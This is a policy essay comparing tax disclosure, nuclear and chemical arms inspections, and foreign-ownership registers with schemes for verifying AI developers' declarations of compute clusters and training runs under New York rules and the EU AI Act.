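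Germans made 28,329 voluntary disclosures that year, about 18,100 more than the 2006 to 2009 average by Langenmayr's estimate. The number nearly tripled even though the terms were the same. The earlier figures are rough because they are extrapolated from two states, but an error large enough to account for the whole increase seems unlikely. Since R was roughly constant, the most plausible explanation is that p rose, or that people believed it had.

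The threat of detection therefore seems to have mattered most. The disclosure programme affected how people came forward and what they paid, but about three-quarters of the extra Americans who disclosed accounts in 2009 did so outside it.

At first, the banks' reports had an effect mainly because owners expected them. The American increase came six years before the first FATCA reports were due, and the French one started four years before the first large exchange. A government can't rely on that expectation for long, because owners will eventually notice if no reports arrive. Once reports do arrive, officials depend less on owners coming forward. Since 2019 the French authorities have used the banks' data to tick the foreign-account box on tax returns in advance, so an owner has to untick it to hide an account that a bank has reported.

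AI developers don't yet face a comparable prospect. Cloud companies would be the closest counterparts of the banks, but the current rules on training runs don't require them to report their customers' large jobs. In New York, p may be close to zero for a company that trains a model in private. The $1,000-a-day penalty also keeps P low, so a developer with much to hide could find it cheaper not to register, even if it expected the state to find it.

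## The case that declarations must be checked by inspection

French tax officials could compare what people declared with what foreign banks reported about them. Arms inspectors rarely have a similar source, because no outside institution holds a state's uranium or nerve gas and reports the amount each year. Arms-control officials therefore treat a declaration as a claim and send inspectors to check it for false entries and omissions.

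States can choose whether to join these treaties, but those that join must quickly declare what they have. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. It must send its first list of that material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The state is not punished for declaring them, but it must then destroy them, so a government that wants to keep its weapons has a strong reason not to declare them.

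### Three declarations in the early 1990s

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the list a state had given them. For each declared plant they worked out a material balance:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 518 kg has 2 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors then ask whether measurement error could explain the 2 kg. This is a good test of a declaration's correctness, but it can't reveal an undeclared plant, because that plant's material appears in none of the four figures.

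Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for years it passed regular inspections of its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave it 15 days to declare any nuclear material usable in weapons, along with its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq admitted to almost nothing nuclear that the IAEA didn't already know about.

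Inspectors learned of other sites from American intelligence and a defector. In June 1991 they photographed trucks driving away with equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to a secret enrichment programme the following month. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter, near the ones they had been visiting.

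North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, all of it in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant for traces. They could date the samples because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the ratio of the two starts again from zero. After t years it is

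americium-241 / plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14) − 1

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same age. They pointed instead to at least three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, and the waste didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown.

These measurements proved that the declaration was wrong, but they didn't show whether grams or kilograms were missing. The IAEA asked to visit two sites that satellite pictures suggested were waste stores. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

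South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. Its first declaration, that October, listed its nuclear material but didn't mention the bombs, which no longer existed. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in March 1993. Inspectors had to go through years of operating records from the country's enrichment plant to establish whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

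The calculation relies on the fact that enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating any. If F is the uranium fed into a plant, P the enriched product, and x the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the leftover waste (W), then

P = F × (xF − xW) / (xP − xW)

Suppose the records show that a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235, and enriched it to 90%. The plant made about 290 kg if the waste still contains 0.45% uranium-235, but about 346 kg if it contains 0.40%. The difference is roughly twice what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb, so inspectors can't rely on logbooks alone and have to measure the waste. Someone reconstructing past training from a cluster's records would face similar uncertainty about utilisation.

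South Africa handed over its records, let inspectors interview staff and allowed them into any site they gave a reason to visit. In 1993 the IAEA reported that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. This did not prove that nothing was missing, but it was much more than inspectors ever established in North Korea.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) says the protocol is meant to let inspectors give assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Each state negotiates its own protocol with the agency, in addition to its safeguards agreement.

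A state with a protocol has 180 days to make a much longer declaration. It must describe its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle (even if it involves no nuclear material), its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report exports of specialised equipment, which gives inspectors a form of third-party reporting. If one state reports selling centrifuge parts to another that has declared no enrichment, inspectors know to question the buyer.

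Inspectors can usually visit a declared location at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site where they are already working. They can take environmental samples, which may contain traces of past work. Under these rules they could have asked to see the other buildings at Tuwaitha. A plant at an address no one had mentioned would still be hard to find, though its suppliers or dust on its workers' clothes might reveal it.

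States can choose whether to sign an additional protocol. The draft final document of an NPT review conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, called this each state's sovereign decision but said a protocol is a legal obligation once in force. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for everyone. Some states sign without bringing their protocol into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Algeria signed in 2018 but that its protocol was not in force by the end of 2024.

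According to the IAEA, 144 states had protocols in force on 30 June 2025, and 138 of them also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six are the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, plus India.

The IAEA words its yearly conclusions differently depending on how much it has been able to check. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report, gives the results for 2025:

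| States with comprehensive agreements | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, assessment complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Protocol in force, assessment continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| No protocol in force | 32 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Older exemption for small holders | 11 | No conclusion |

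A conclusion about "all" rather than "declared" covers the completeness of a state's declarations as well as their correctness. After nearly three decades of the protocol, the agency draws this stronger conclusion for 75 of 182 states, or 41%. The right to inspect doesn't settle completeness quickly, since another 63 states have accepted the protocol and are still waiting for that conclusion. Even when the agency draws it, it is inferring completeness from having searched and found no sign of anything undeclared.

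The 11 states in the last row have few or no nuclear activities. They still hold the original version of an agreement that excuses such states from most reporting and inspection. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about states that keep the original version, of which there were 15 at the end of 2024. A regulator that excused small AI developers from reporting would likewise be unable to confirm that they had stayed small.

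The IAEA treated the remaining state, Iran, separately. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which the agency judged to have been part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors had found the evidence, but Iran never gave a technically credible explanation, and they couldn't complete the account without its help.

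Since then inspectors have lost track of even some declared material. ABC Color's *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso* (2026) reports that the agency has been unable to keep track of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. In September 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said inspectors had done no verification in Iran for more than six months. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) adds that he mentioned one exception, an inspection at the Bushehr power station in June. The agency's knowledge of a stock it once measured therefore becomes less certain every month that inspectors can't return.

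### Chemical weapons in Libya and Syria

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, have twice learnt from a new government what the old one had hidden. Libya joined the convention in 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi publicly gave up his weapons programmes, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. Inspectors checked that stock and watched its destruction begin. Gaddafi fell in 2011, and within weeks the new authorities reported more mustard agent and a supply of artillery shells. Inspectors examined both in January 2012 and confirmed the shells were chemical munitions.

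For seven years, inspectors had visited a country whose declaration was largely correct but incomplete. The convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member used that power in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources or being wrong in public.

Problems with Syria's declaration emerged much sooner. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

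An OPCW team then began comparing the declaration with samples, documents and interviews. Syria amended it more than a dozen times, once to add a plant for making the poison ricin. The amendments tended to follow questions from inspectors, who had found traces of nerve agents where the government had declared none, so they are weak evidence of honest correction. UN News (2025) describes more than a decade of incomplete or inconsistent disclosures and a process long hindered by lack of access.

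After Assad fell in December 2024, his successors invited the inspectors back. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that teams visited 19 locations between March 2025 and January 2026, only four of which Assad's government had declared. They took six samples, collected more than 6,000 documents and interviewed former weapons experts. By March 2026 the OPCW (2026) had begun to reassess the whole programme and draw up a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions.

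In March, the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), told the Security Council that conflict in the region had put further visits on hold. When inspectors returned in May, they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several locations. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August and, as of late November, had just identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria's new government said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

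The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reported in January 2026 that more than 100 sites may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program, in addition to the 26 declared. The Associated Press gave the same figures in May.

If Syria should have declared 100 of the suspected sites, its declaration was about 21% complete (26 of 126 sites). But some of the 100 may not qualify. By January, inspectors had said that at least two locations from their 2025 visits could be declarable. If those two were among the 15 undeclared places they had visited, and the rest of the 100 were similar, only about 13 would qualify and the declaration would have been about two-thirds complete. That estimate predates the discoveries in May, and inspectors probably didn't choose their first sites at random, so the true figure could be well outside this range.

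By weight the declaration may have been much more complete, since dozens of munitions are a small amount compared with 1,300 tonnes. But even that many munitions could kill a large number of people. Asharq Al-Awsat puts the number killed at Ghouta at more than 1,400, from an attack with at least ten rockets.

UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that Syria's Assad government had also failed to declare nuclear material. According to Dünya, Grossi said the new government's openness had resolved the outstanding questions.

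### What inspectors needed

These cases differ in four ways that seem to explain how far the inspectors got.

| Case | Access | Independent evidence | Records | Willing government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Wide, after defeat in war | Intelligence and a defector | Some, seized by inspectors | No | Secret programme exposed |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Refused at two key sites | Samples and satellite pictures | Contradicted by samples | No | Declaration disproved, missing amount unknown |
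| South Africa, 1991–93 | Wide | Measurements of material | Years of plant records | Yes | Declaration judged consistent |
| Syria, 2013–24 | Limited | Samples | Incomplete | No | Gaps found, their size unknown |
| Syria since 2025 | Wide, where safe | Samples and interviews | Over 100,000 pages | Yes | Hidden weapons found, search continuing |

Independent evidence was enough to show that a declaration was false, but inspectors needed access and records to work out how far off it was. A willing government usually supplied both. Iraq is the exception. It had to let inspectors go anywhere they wanted because it had just lost a war, and few governments will ever be in that position.

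Iraq also shows that a state telling the truth may be unable to prove it without records. In 1991 it secretly destroyed much of its stock of banned weapons without inspectors present or proper accounts, so it couldn't later prove what it had done. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, citing hidden weapons, and their own search found no stockpiles. An AI developer that deleted its computing logs might likewise be unable to show that an unexplained job had been harmless.

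This evidence is biased because people can study only the cases where something came to light. Libya's declaration, which omitted some of its mustard agent, would still look successfully verified if Gaddafi had stayed in power. Nobody knows how many of the declarations inspectors now accept have similar omissions. The arms-control record is therefore good evidence that unchecked declarations can be false, but much weaker evidence that checked ones are complete.

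### Applying the method to AI

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's framework when they separated declared uses of AI computing from undeclared ones. In their scheme, a company or state would confidentially declare which large compute clusters it owned and what it had used them for. An outside inspector would then have four things to establish:

- that each declared training run, or other use, happened as described;
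- that it complied with the rules, for example by passing a required safety test;
- that known data centres had done no other large job;
- that there were no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips.

Most of these tasks have a rough counterpart in the nuclear cases. Checking that a run happened as described is like measuring a declared stock of uranium. Unexplained use of a known data centre resembles the secret work at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors were already visiting. Inspectors would look for such use with compute accounting, which checks whether the declared uses add up to nearly all the computation the cluster could have done. A hidden data centre is like an undeclared enrichment plant, and finding one takes different methods, such as tracing chips or studying satellite images.

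All four checks have to work, because a violator can choose which one to evade. Suppose an inspector has a 90% chance of catching a false description, 80% of catching a breach of the rules in a declared run, 70% of catching an unexplained job in a known data centre, and 20% of finding a hidden data centre. A developer that wanted to break the rules would use a hidden data centre, if it could afford one, and would have a 20% chance of getting caught. Raising the chance of catching an unexplained job from 70% to 95% would not change that developer's risk.

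A developer might also split a violation between a known cluster and a hidden one. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a company could train a single model using 6×10^25 FLOP in the known cluster's spare time and another 6×10^25 at the hidden one, exceeding the limit in total but not at either site. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. Any run above 10^26 FLOP that is split between two sites must use more than 5×10^25 at one of them, so one of the checks should catch it.

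An inspector visiting a developer on New York's register would have no declared run to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues more broadly that outside verification is still needed when developers self-report.

Unlike the IAEA, a national regulator could ask a court to order access to a company on its own territory. Inspections under an agreement between rival governments would depend on each state's consent, as nuclear inspections do. Baker and colleagues note that a state's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation. The IAEA's board treated North Korea's refusal that way in 1993 and reported the country to the Security Council, but the inspectors still did not get access.

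### General-purpose chips and secret workloads

The usual objection to copying nuclear inspections is that AI chips have many ordinary uses. A centrifuge hall has few uses besides enriching uranium, so finding an undeclared one is strong evidence of a violation. The same AI chips, however, can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run a scientific simulation. Baker and colleagues accept that there is "a large leap" from locating a data centre to working out what it does.

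Chemical weapons inspectors have faced a similar problem with chlorine, which purifies drinking water but has also been used to kill people in Syria. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't require states to declare ordinary stocks of chlorine, but it bans any use of it as a weapon. Inspectors can't learn much about whether a country has complied by counting its chlorine, so they have to find out how the country used it. AI chips are more like chlorine than enriched uranium in this respect.

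The second half of the objection is that checking what a company did with its chips can expose secrets. An inspector can weigh a drum of uranium without learning much that is secret. To check a training run directly, however, the inspector would have to examine the model's parameters, training code and data, which are the developer's most valuable property. A rival government would welcome the chance to send inspectors with that access. Some of the data may also contain private information about the developer's users.

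Baker and colleagues answer partly by limiting inspections to jobs that take thousands of advanced chips several months, which would leave smaller users alone. They also argue that computing power is the least intrusive thing to count, because electricity has far more uses than AI chips do, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are much easier to hide. They consider a cluster's location less sensitive than what runs on it. Even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

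To check the workloads themselves, they propose technology that lets an inspector test a model without seeing it. Some recent chips already offer a version called confidential computing. The developer and the inspector first read and approve a test program. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, and the inspector supplies the encrypted test questions. The chip lets only the approved program decrypt them, and it signs the result so that both sides can tell which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of test with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

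A test that reports only "pass" or "fail" releases one bit. A thousand such tests would release at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 400 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains 6.4 trillion, so an inspector could not copy the model from the results. A single well-chosen question might still reveal something the developer wanted to keep secret. The developer could guard against this by reading the questions in advance, but it could then also prepare the model to pass them.

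An alternative is a small cluster that both sides guard. The developer would bring in its records, and the inspector would use its own programs to rerun parts of the declared training and check whether the results matched. The inspector could take only a short verdict out of the cluster, however much information was brought in. Meters on the developer's machines could provide evidence of how heavily the chips had been used.

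Much of this technology is unproven. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current forms of confidential computing, and the UN board doubts that it is secure against everything a state could do. The chips might also come from a supplier that one side doesn't trust. Devices that monitor chips' power use or the traffic between them need more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined government. The UN board reports that expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

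The methods ready now depend on people. Staff could report violations through a protected channel, inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could look for contradictions. These methods helped in Iraq and Syria. Baker and colleagues consider them useful but can't say how effective they would be, since a violation that needs only a few loyal employees is much harder to expose than one that needs hundreds.

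Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of checks, three that use technology and three that rely on people. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, it would escape all of them one time in eight. It would escape more often if the checks shared a weakness, such as a government that controls both the chip supplier and the staff. Baker and colleagues published the proposal as a working paper before formal peer review, and they describe the technical layers as probably easy to get around until researchers make substantial progress.

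Even a working inspection system would not stay effective indefinitely with a fixed threshold. Chips and training methods keep improving, so the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks each year and eventually falls below the scale inspectors can monitor. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while others prepare defences. The IAEA has had more time because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hasn't fallen in the same way.

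Inspectors would also have to decide how to handle unclear results, such as a cluster whose declared jobs explain only 85% of its power use. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then running a focused investigation or monitoring more closely, and in serious cases temporarily pausing the cluster or imposing a partial penalty. A developer that had kept good records could settle most such questions at the first step.

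## Whether registration duties reach actors abroad

A registration duty reaches a foreign actor only if the law covers that actor, the authority can find out that it exists, and the actor would lose something by not registering. A country could pass a law covering every AI developer in the world and know all their names, but a developer with no business there could still ignore the law. Similarly, inspectors who find an unexplained job on a cluster can ask its owner about it, but an owner abroad may have no reason to reply.

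The rule for offshore accounts can be adapted to show why. An actor that weighs only costs comes forward when R, the cost of registering, is less than pP, the chance of being found multiplied by the loss that would follow. For an actor abroad, that loss can't exceed what the authority is able to seize or block. Let F be the penalty in the law, and A the value of everything the actor has within the authority's reach, including the profit it expects from future sales there. Then

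P = min(F, A)

Suppose the fine is €15 million and a foreign developer's assets and expected profits in the EU are worth €2 million. P is then €2 million, and doubling the fine would change nothing. If registering would cost the developer more than €2 million, it would rather give up the market, even if the authority were certain to find it. (A is larger if courts in the developer's own country will help to collect the fine.)

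### Foreign owners of British land

Land gives an authority unusually strong leverage over foreign owners, because they can't move it abroad. The British government used this leverage in its Register of Overseas Entities, which opened on 1 August 2022 after Parliament rushed the law through in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Register of Overseas Entities* (2023), from Companies House, the government's company registry, explains that overseas entities owning land in the UK must declare their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them) or their managing officers. Entities that already owned land had until 31 January 2023 to register.

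The duty doesn't cover all foreign-owned land. According to Ross Martin's *Register of Overseas Entities*, a guide from a tax information site, it applies to land acquired since 1 January 1999 in England and Wales and since 8 December 2014 in Scotland. An offshore company that bought a London office block in 1998 and owns no other land in the UK can therefore lawfully stay off the register. Selling land after 28 February 2022 did not remove the duty to register, but if an entity had no land left, the authority had no dealings to block.

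Finding the owners was fairly easy because the land registries already recorded them. Companies House compared its registrations with those records and wrote to the owners who had not registered. Its *Second letter to overseas entities who own or lease property or land* (2023) told each recipient that land registry data showed it might own or lease land and that it had not registered.

The penalty could also be imposed without finding anyone abroad. Today's Conveyancer's *Register of Overseas Entities* reports that the Land Registry added a restriction to the title of each affected property. Most restrictions took effect on 1 February 2023, the day after the window closed. Since then, with limited exceptions, the Land Registry will not record a sale, a mortgage or a lease of more than seven years unless the owner has registered with Companies House. A buyer's solicitor will see the restriction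 when checking the title, and a bank is unlikely to lend against land if it can't register its mortgage.

An owner that lets flats on one-year leases and has no plans to sell or borrow can carry on much as before. The restriction affects the owner only when it needs to make a blocked transaction, which could be decades away. Law firm Howard Kennedy's *Economic Crime Transparency and Enforcement Act 2022 update* notes that unregistered entities and some of their officers also face fines and criminal liability, but those are harder to enforce against people abroad.

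Howard Kennedy also cites Land Registry figures suggesting that about 31,500 entities had to register. Only 4,844 had done so by late November 2022. A 2023 ministerial statement published by UK Parliament estimated that 7,000 had not yet complied, which implies that about 24,500 had.

| Date | Registered | Completeness against 31,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2022 | 4,844 | 15% |
| 31 December 2022 | 9,994 | 32% |
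| Ministerial statement, 2023 | About 24,500 | 78% |

Nearly half of the entities on the list therefore registered between the end of December and the minister's estimate. Some may have been reluctant, but the process was also slow. A UK agent had to verify each entity's owners no more than three months before it registered, and Howard Kennedy thinks legislators underestimated how long the process would take.

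The 78% figure is probably too low. According to the ministerial statement, some of the missing entities might have changed their names or ceased to exist. If 2,000 of the 7,000 no longer existed, the register would have held 24,500 of 29,500 entities, or 83%. Officials were asking company registries abroad about the missing entities, starting with the places where most were based.

Ross Martin's *Offshore entities miss registration deadline* reports a much worse result. Research by the BBC and Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found that some 18,000 of an estimated 50,000 entities missed the deadline, which would make the register 64% complete. But the estimated total is far above the Land Registry's, and it may count properties rather than owners, since one company can own many properties. The researchers compared Land Registry data with Companies House records, so mismatched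 names could also have made some registered entities look unregistered. The minister's figure seems the better guide to how many entities were missing.

### The people behind the entities

A register of entities can be almost complete and still not identify the people who own them. Broadly, a beneficial owner is someone who holds more than 25% of an entity's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or has significant influence over it in some other way. If five unrelated investors each hold 20%, the entity may have no beneficial owner, and it complies fully by reporting its managers instead.

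Trusts conceal owners in a different way. A trustee holds the shares for other people's benefit, so the owner that the entity names may be a professional firm that manages assets for hundreds of families. The entity must also send details of the trust to Companies House, but the public register doesn't show them. Companies House may therefore know who benefits from a building when a journalist or neighbour can't find out.

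A nominee also holds shares for someone else, but the law requires the entity to name the person behind the nominee. An entity that names the nominee as the real owner has made a false declaration. The verifying agent is supposed to catch this. Because the agent is based and supervised in the UK, the authorities can punish one that doesn't do its job. But the agent depends heavily on the client's papers, which may not include a private agreement between the nominee and the real owner.

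The figures below are invented, but they show how far apart the two kinds of completeness can be.

| 100 entities that should register | Number | Public can see the owner | Companies House can see the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered, real owner named | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| Registered, trustee named | 20 | No | Yes, from the trust details |
| Registered, only managers named | 15 | No | No |
| Registered, nominee falsely named as owner | 5 | No | No |
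| Not registered | 5 | No | No |

This register is 95% complete for entities, but the public can use it to identify an owner in only 55 cases, and Companies House can in 75. Stricter enforcement of the deadline could add at most five entities. It would not help with the 15 that named only their managers, some of which have no single owner. A list of AI developers that omits their training runs, as New York's does, has a similar weakness.

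### American companies with foreign owners

The United States chose a much narrower group to register. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in an American state still had to report, but they no longer had to name American owners.

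The government can find these companies in state records, and they have business in the country to lose. But someone abroad who wants to hold American property discreetly can easily form a company in Delaware instead, which the revised rule doesn't require to report. Britain doesn't have the same gap, because companies formed in the UK must declare their owners on a separate register.

A duty that applied only to foreign AI developers would be just as easy to avoid, since a developer could train its models through a local subsidiary. A law can prevent this by covering domestic companies too, or by treating a group of companies as one, as New York does when it counts affiliates' revenue.

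### People who act for foreign governments

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme covers a wider group, and the police can reach most of the people who must register. Anyone who carries out political influence activities in the UK at the direction of a foreign power must declare the arrangement. An "enhanced tier" covers more kinds of activity for governments that ministers have specified, currently those of Russia and Iran. According to the Home Office's *Impact assessment* (2023), the duty applies whatever a person's nationality, and failing to register political influence work can lead to up to two years in prison.

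The scheme started on 1 July 2025, with a grace period for existing arrangements until 1 October, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025). The public register had 11 entries by 5 March 2026, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026), in which the minister declined to say how many other registrations there were. The government publishes enhanced-tier registrations only if they involve political influence, so the full register may be considerably longer. The minister promised an annual report giving totals for both tiers as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026.

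Even with the full total, nobody could work out how complete the register is, because a consultant's arrangement with a foreign embassy doesn't appear in a land registry or any similar record. The Home Office had no data, from inside or outside government, on how many people were in such arrangements, and one of the scheme's aims was to find out. It did forecast first-year registrations, as the minister pointed out in another answer published by Parallel Parliament, and assumed that the number might fall between those in Australia's and America's schemes. That forecast doesn't show how many people should register.

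Canada also published a forecast of registrations under its new law. People with existing arrangements had from 4 August to 3 October 2026 to register, and the foreign influence commissioner's office received about 30 submissions. Global News' *Canada’s new foreign agents database has received just 30 registrations* compares this with a government estimate of 2,422, covering 1,550 businesses and 872 individuals. Bronskill (2026), in *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows*, cites a lower official figure of about 1,767 registrants a year. The submissions equal about 1.2% of the higher figure and 1.7% of the lower one.

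Neither percentage accurately measures completeness. The government based its forecast partly on Australia's registers, so it wouldn't include people determined to stay hidden. In Western Standard's *Foreign influence registry receives only 30 filings*, the commissioner says his office doesn't yet know how many people have arrangements that the law covers. He also expects more registrations as people learn about the law, which is plausible because the deadline had passed only three days earlier. SBS's *Foreign influence list registrations flop* reports that Australia's list started similarly in 2019, with nine names at the end of a three-month grace period, although failing to register could mean up to five years in prison.

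Canada's penalties go up to C$1 million, so weak penalties don't explain the low count there. Ignorance of the law and a low chance of getting caught are more likely reasons. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, a fine of C$1 million is an expected loss of only C$10,000. The first two entries on the Canadian register were an honorary consul of South Korea and someone who had run educational and leadership events for the US State Department. Neither sounds like a covert agent, but two entries are too few to show who hasn't registered.

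The British land register was much more successful at registering foreign owners because officials had a list of them and could block their sales. The foreign influence schemes can carry prison terms or large fines, but their officials have no comparable list.

### A representative inside the European Union

AI regulators have some ability to find foreign developers and some leverage over them. A foreign developer that sells a model in Europe has to advertise it, so officials can learn that it exists, and the developer could lose those sales if it doesn't register.

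Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and supply it to the Commission's AI Office on request. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

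The duty to appoint a representative resembles the British requirement for a verifying agent. Both make a foreign actor involve someone local with a reputation, and perhaps a licence, to protect. But a provider has to come forward to appoint a representative, so the duty does little to reveal providers the AI Office has never heard of. The representative also does not pay the provider's fines.

### The information requests of August 2026

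The AI Office tested its authority over foreign developers within a month of gaining its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Some requests covered safety and security, and others covered copyright and training data.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Mätzler is also well placed to know, since his firm acts as a representative for providers.

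The number of recipients is less certain. Mondaq and Euractiv report that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. But *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who put the total for safety and copyright together at more than 30 companies across the United States, Europe and Asia. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, so 30 is probably the total for both subjects. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

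According to Mondaq, the companies asked about copyright had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Euractiv reports that either omission was enough to prompt a request. Some of these companies may not have broken any rule, because the grace period for older models, which lasts until August 2027, also covers these summaries (PYMNTS, *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data*, 2025).

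The requests are evidence that some known companies hadn't engaged with the regulator, but not that there were undeclared training runs. The AI Office could write only to companies it had already identified, and the duty to summarise training data also covers models far below 10^25 FLOP. Whether a company replied doesn't reveal whether it has trained a model above that threshold, since a company that replied might have a large unreleased model that it didn't mention. The list of recipients is also a poor guide to who has the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety requests left out some providers because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

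The requests may show more about whether foreign companies think they have to answer. Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't reply can expect a second request and risks a fine if it ignores that too. Mondaq says that ignoring a request or giving misleading answers can bring the same maximum fine as other breaches by these providers, and that in serious cases the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU. A Chinese company with no European office might not pay a fine, but it would lose its European customers if the AI Office restricted its model.

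The AI Office can also learn about foreign models from the businesses that use them. Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products can complain about its provider, and Mätzler describes new channels for these complaints and for whistleblowers. A European company that couldn't get the technical documentation for a Chinese model would have a commercial reason to report the provider. This works only if someone in Europe is using the model.

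### A developer with nothing in the jurisdiction

The hold weakens as a developer's ties to Europe become fewer. Suppose four foreign developers each train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Foreign developer | Does the EU duty apply? | How could the Commission learn of it? | What could the developer lose in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to its model in Europe | Yes | Advertising and customers | European sales |
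| Offers its model as a free download and earns its money elsewhere | Yes, if the release is part of its business | The model is public | Very little |
| Rents chips in Europe to train a model for its own staff | Probably not | The data centre's owner, if asked | Access to the chips |
| Sells, owns and rents nothing in Europe, and keeps its model private | No | Leaks or intelligence | Nothing |

With the free download, officials would know which company had broken the rules and could order websites in the EU to stop offering the model, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. A company might still comply if it wanted European customers later.

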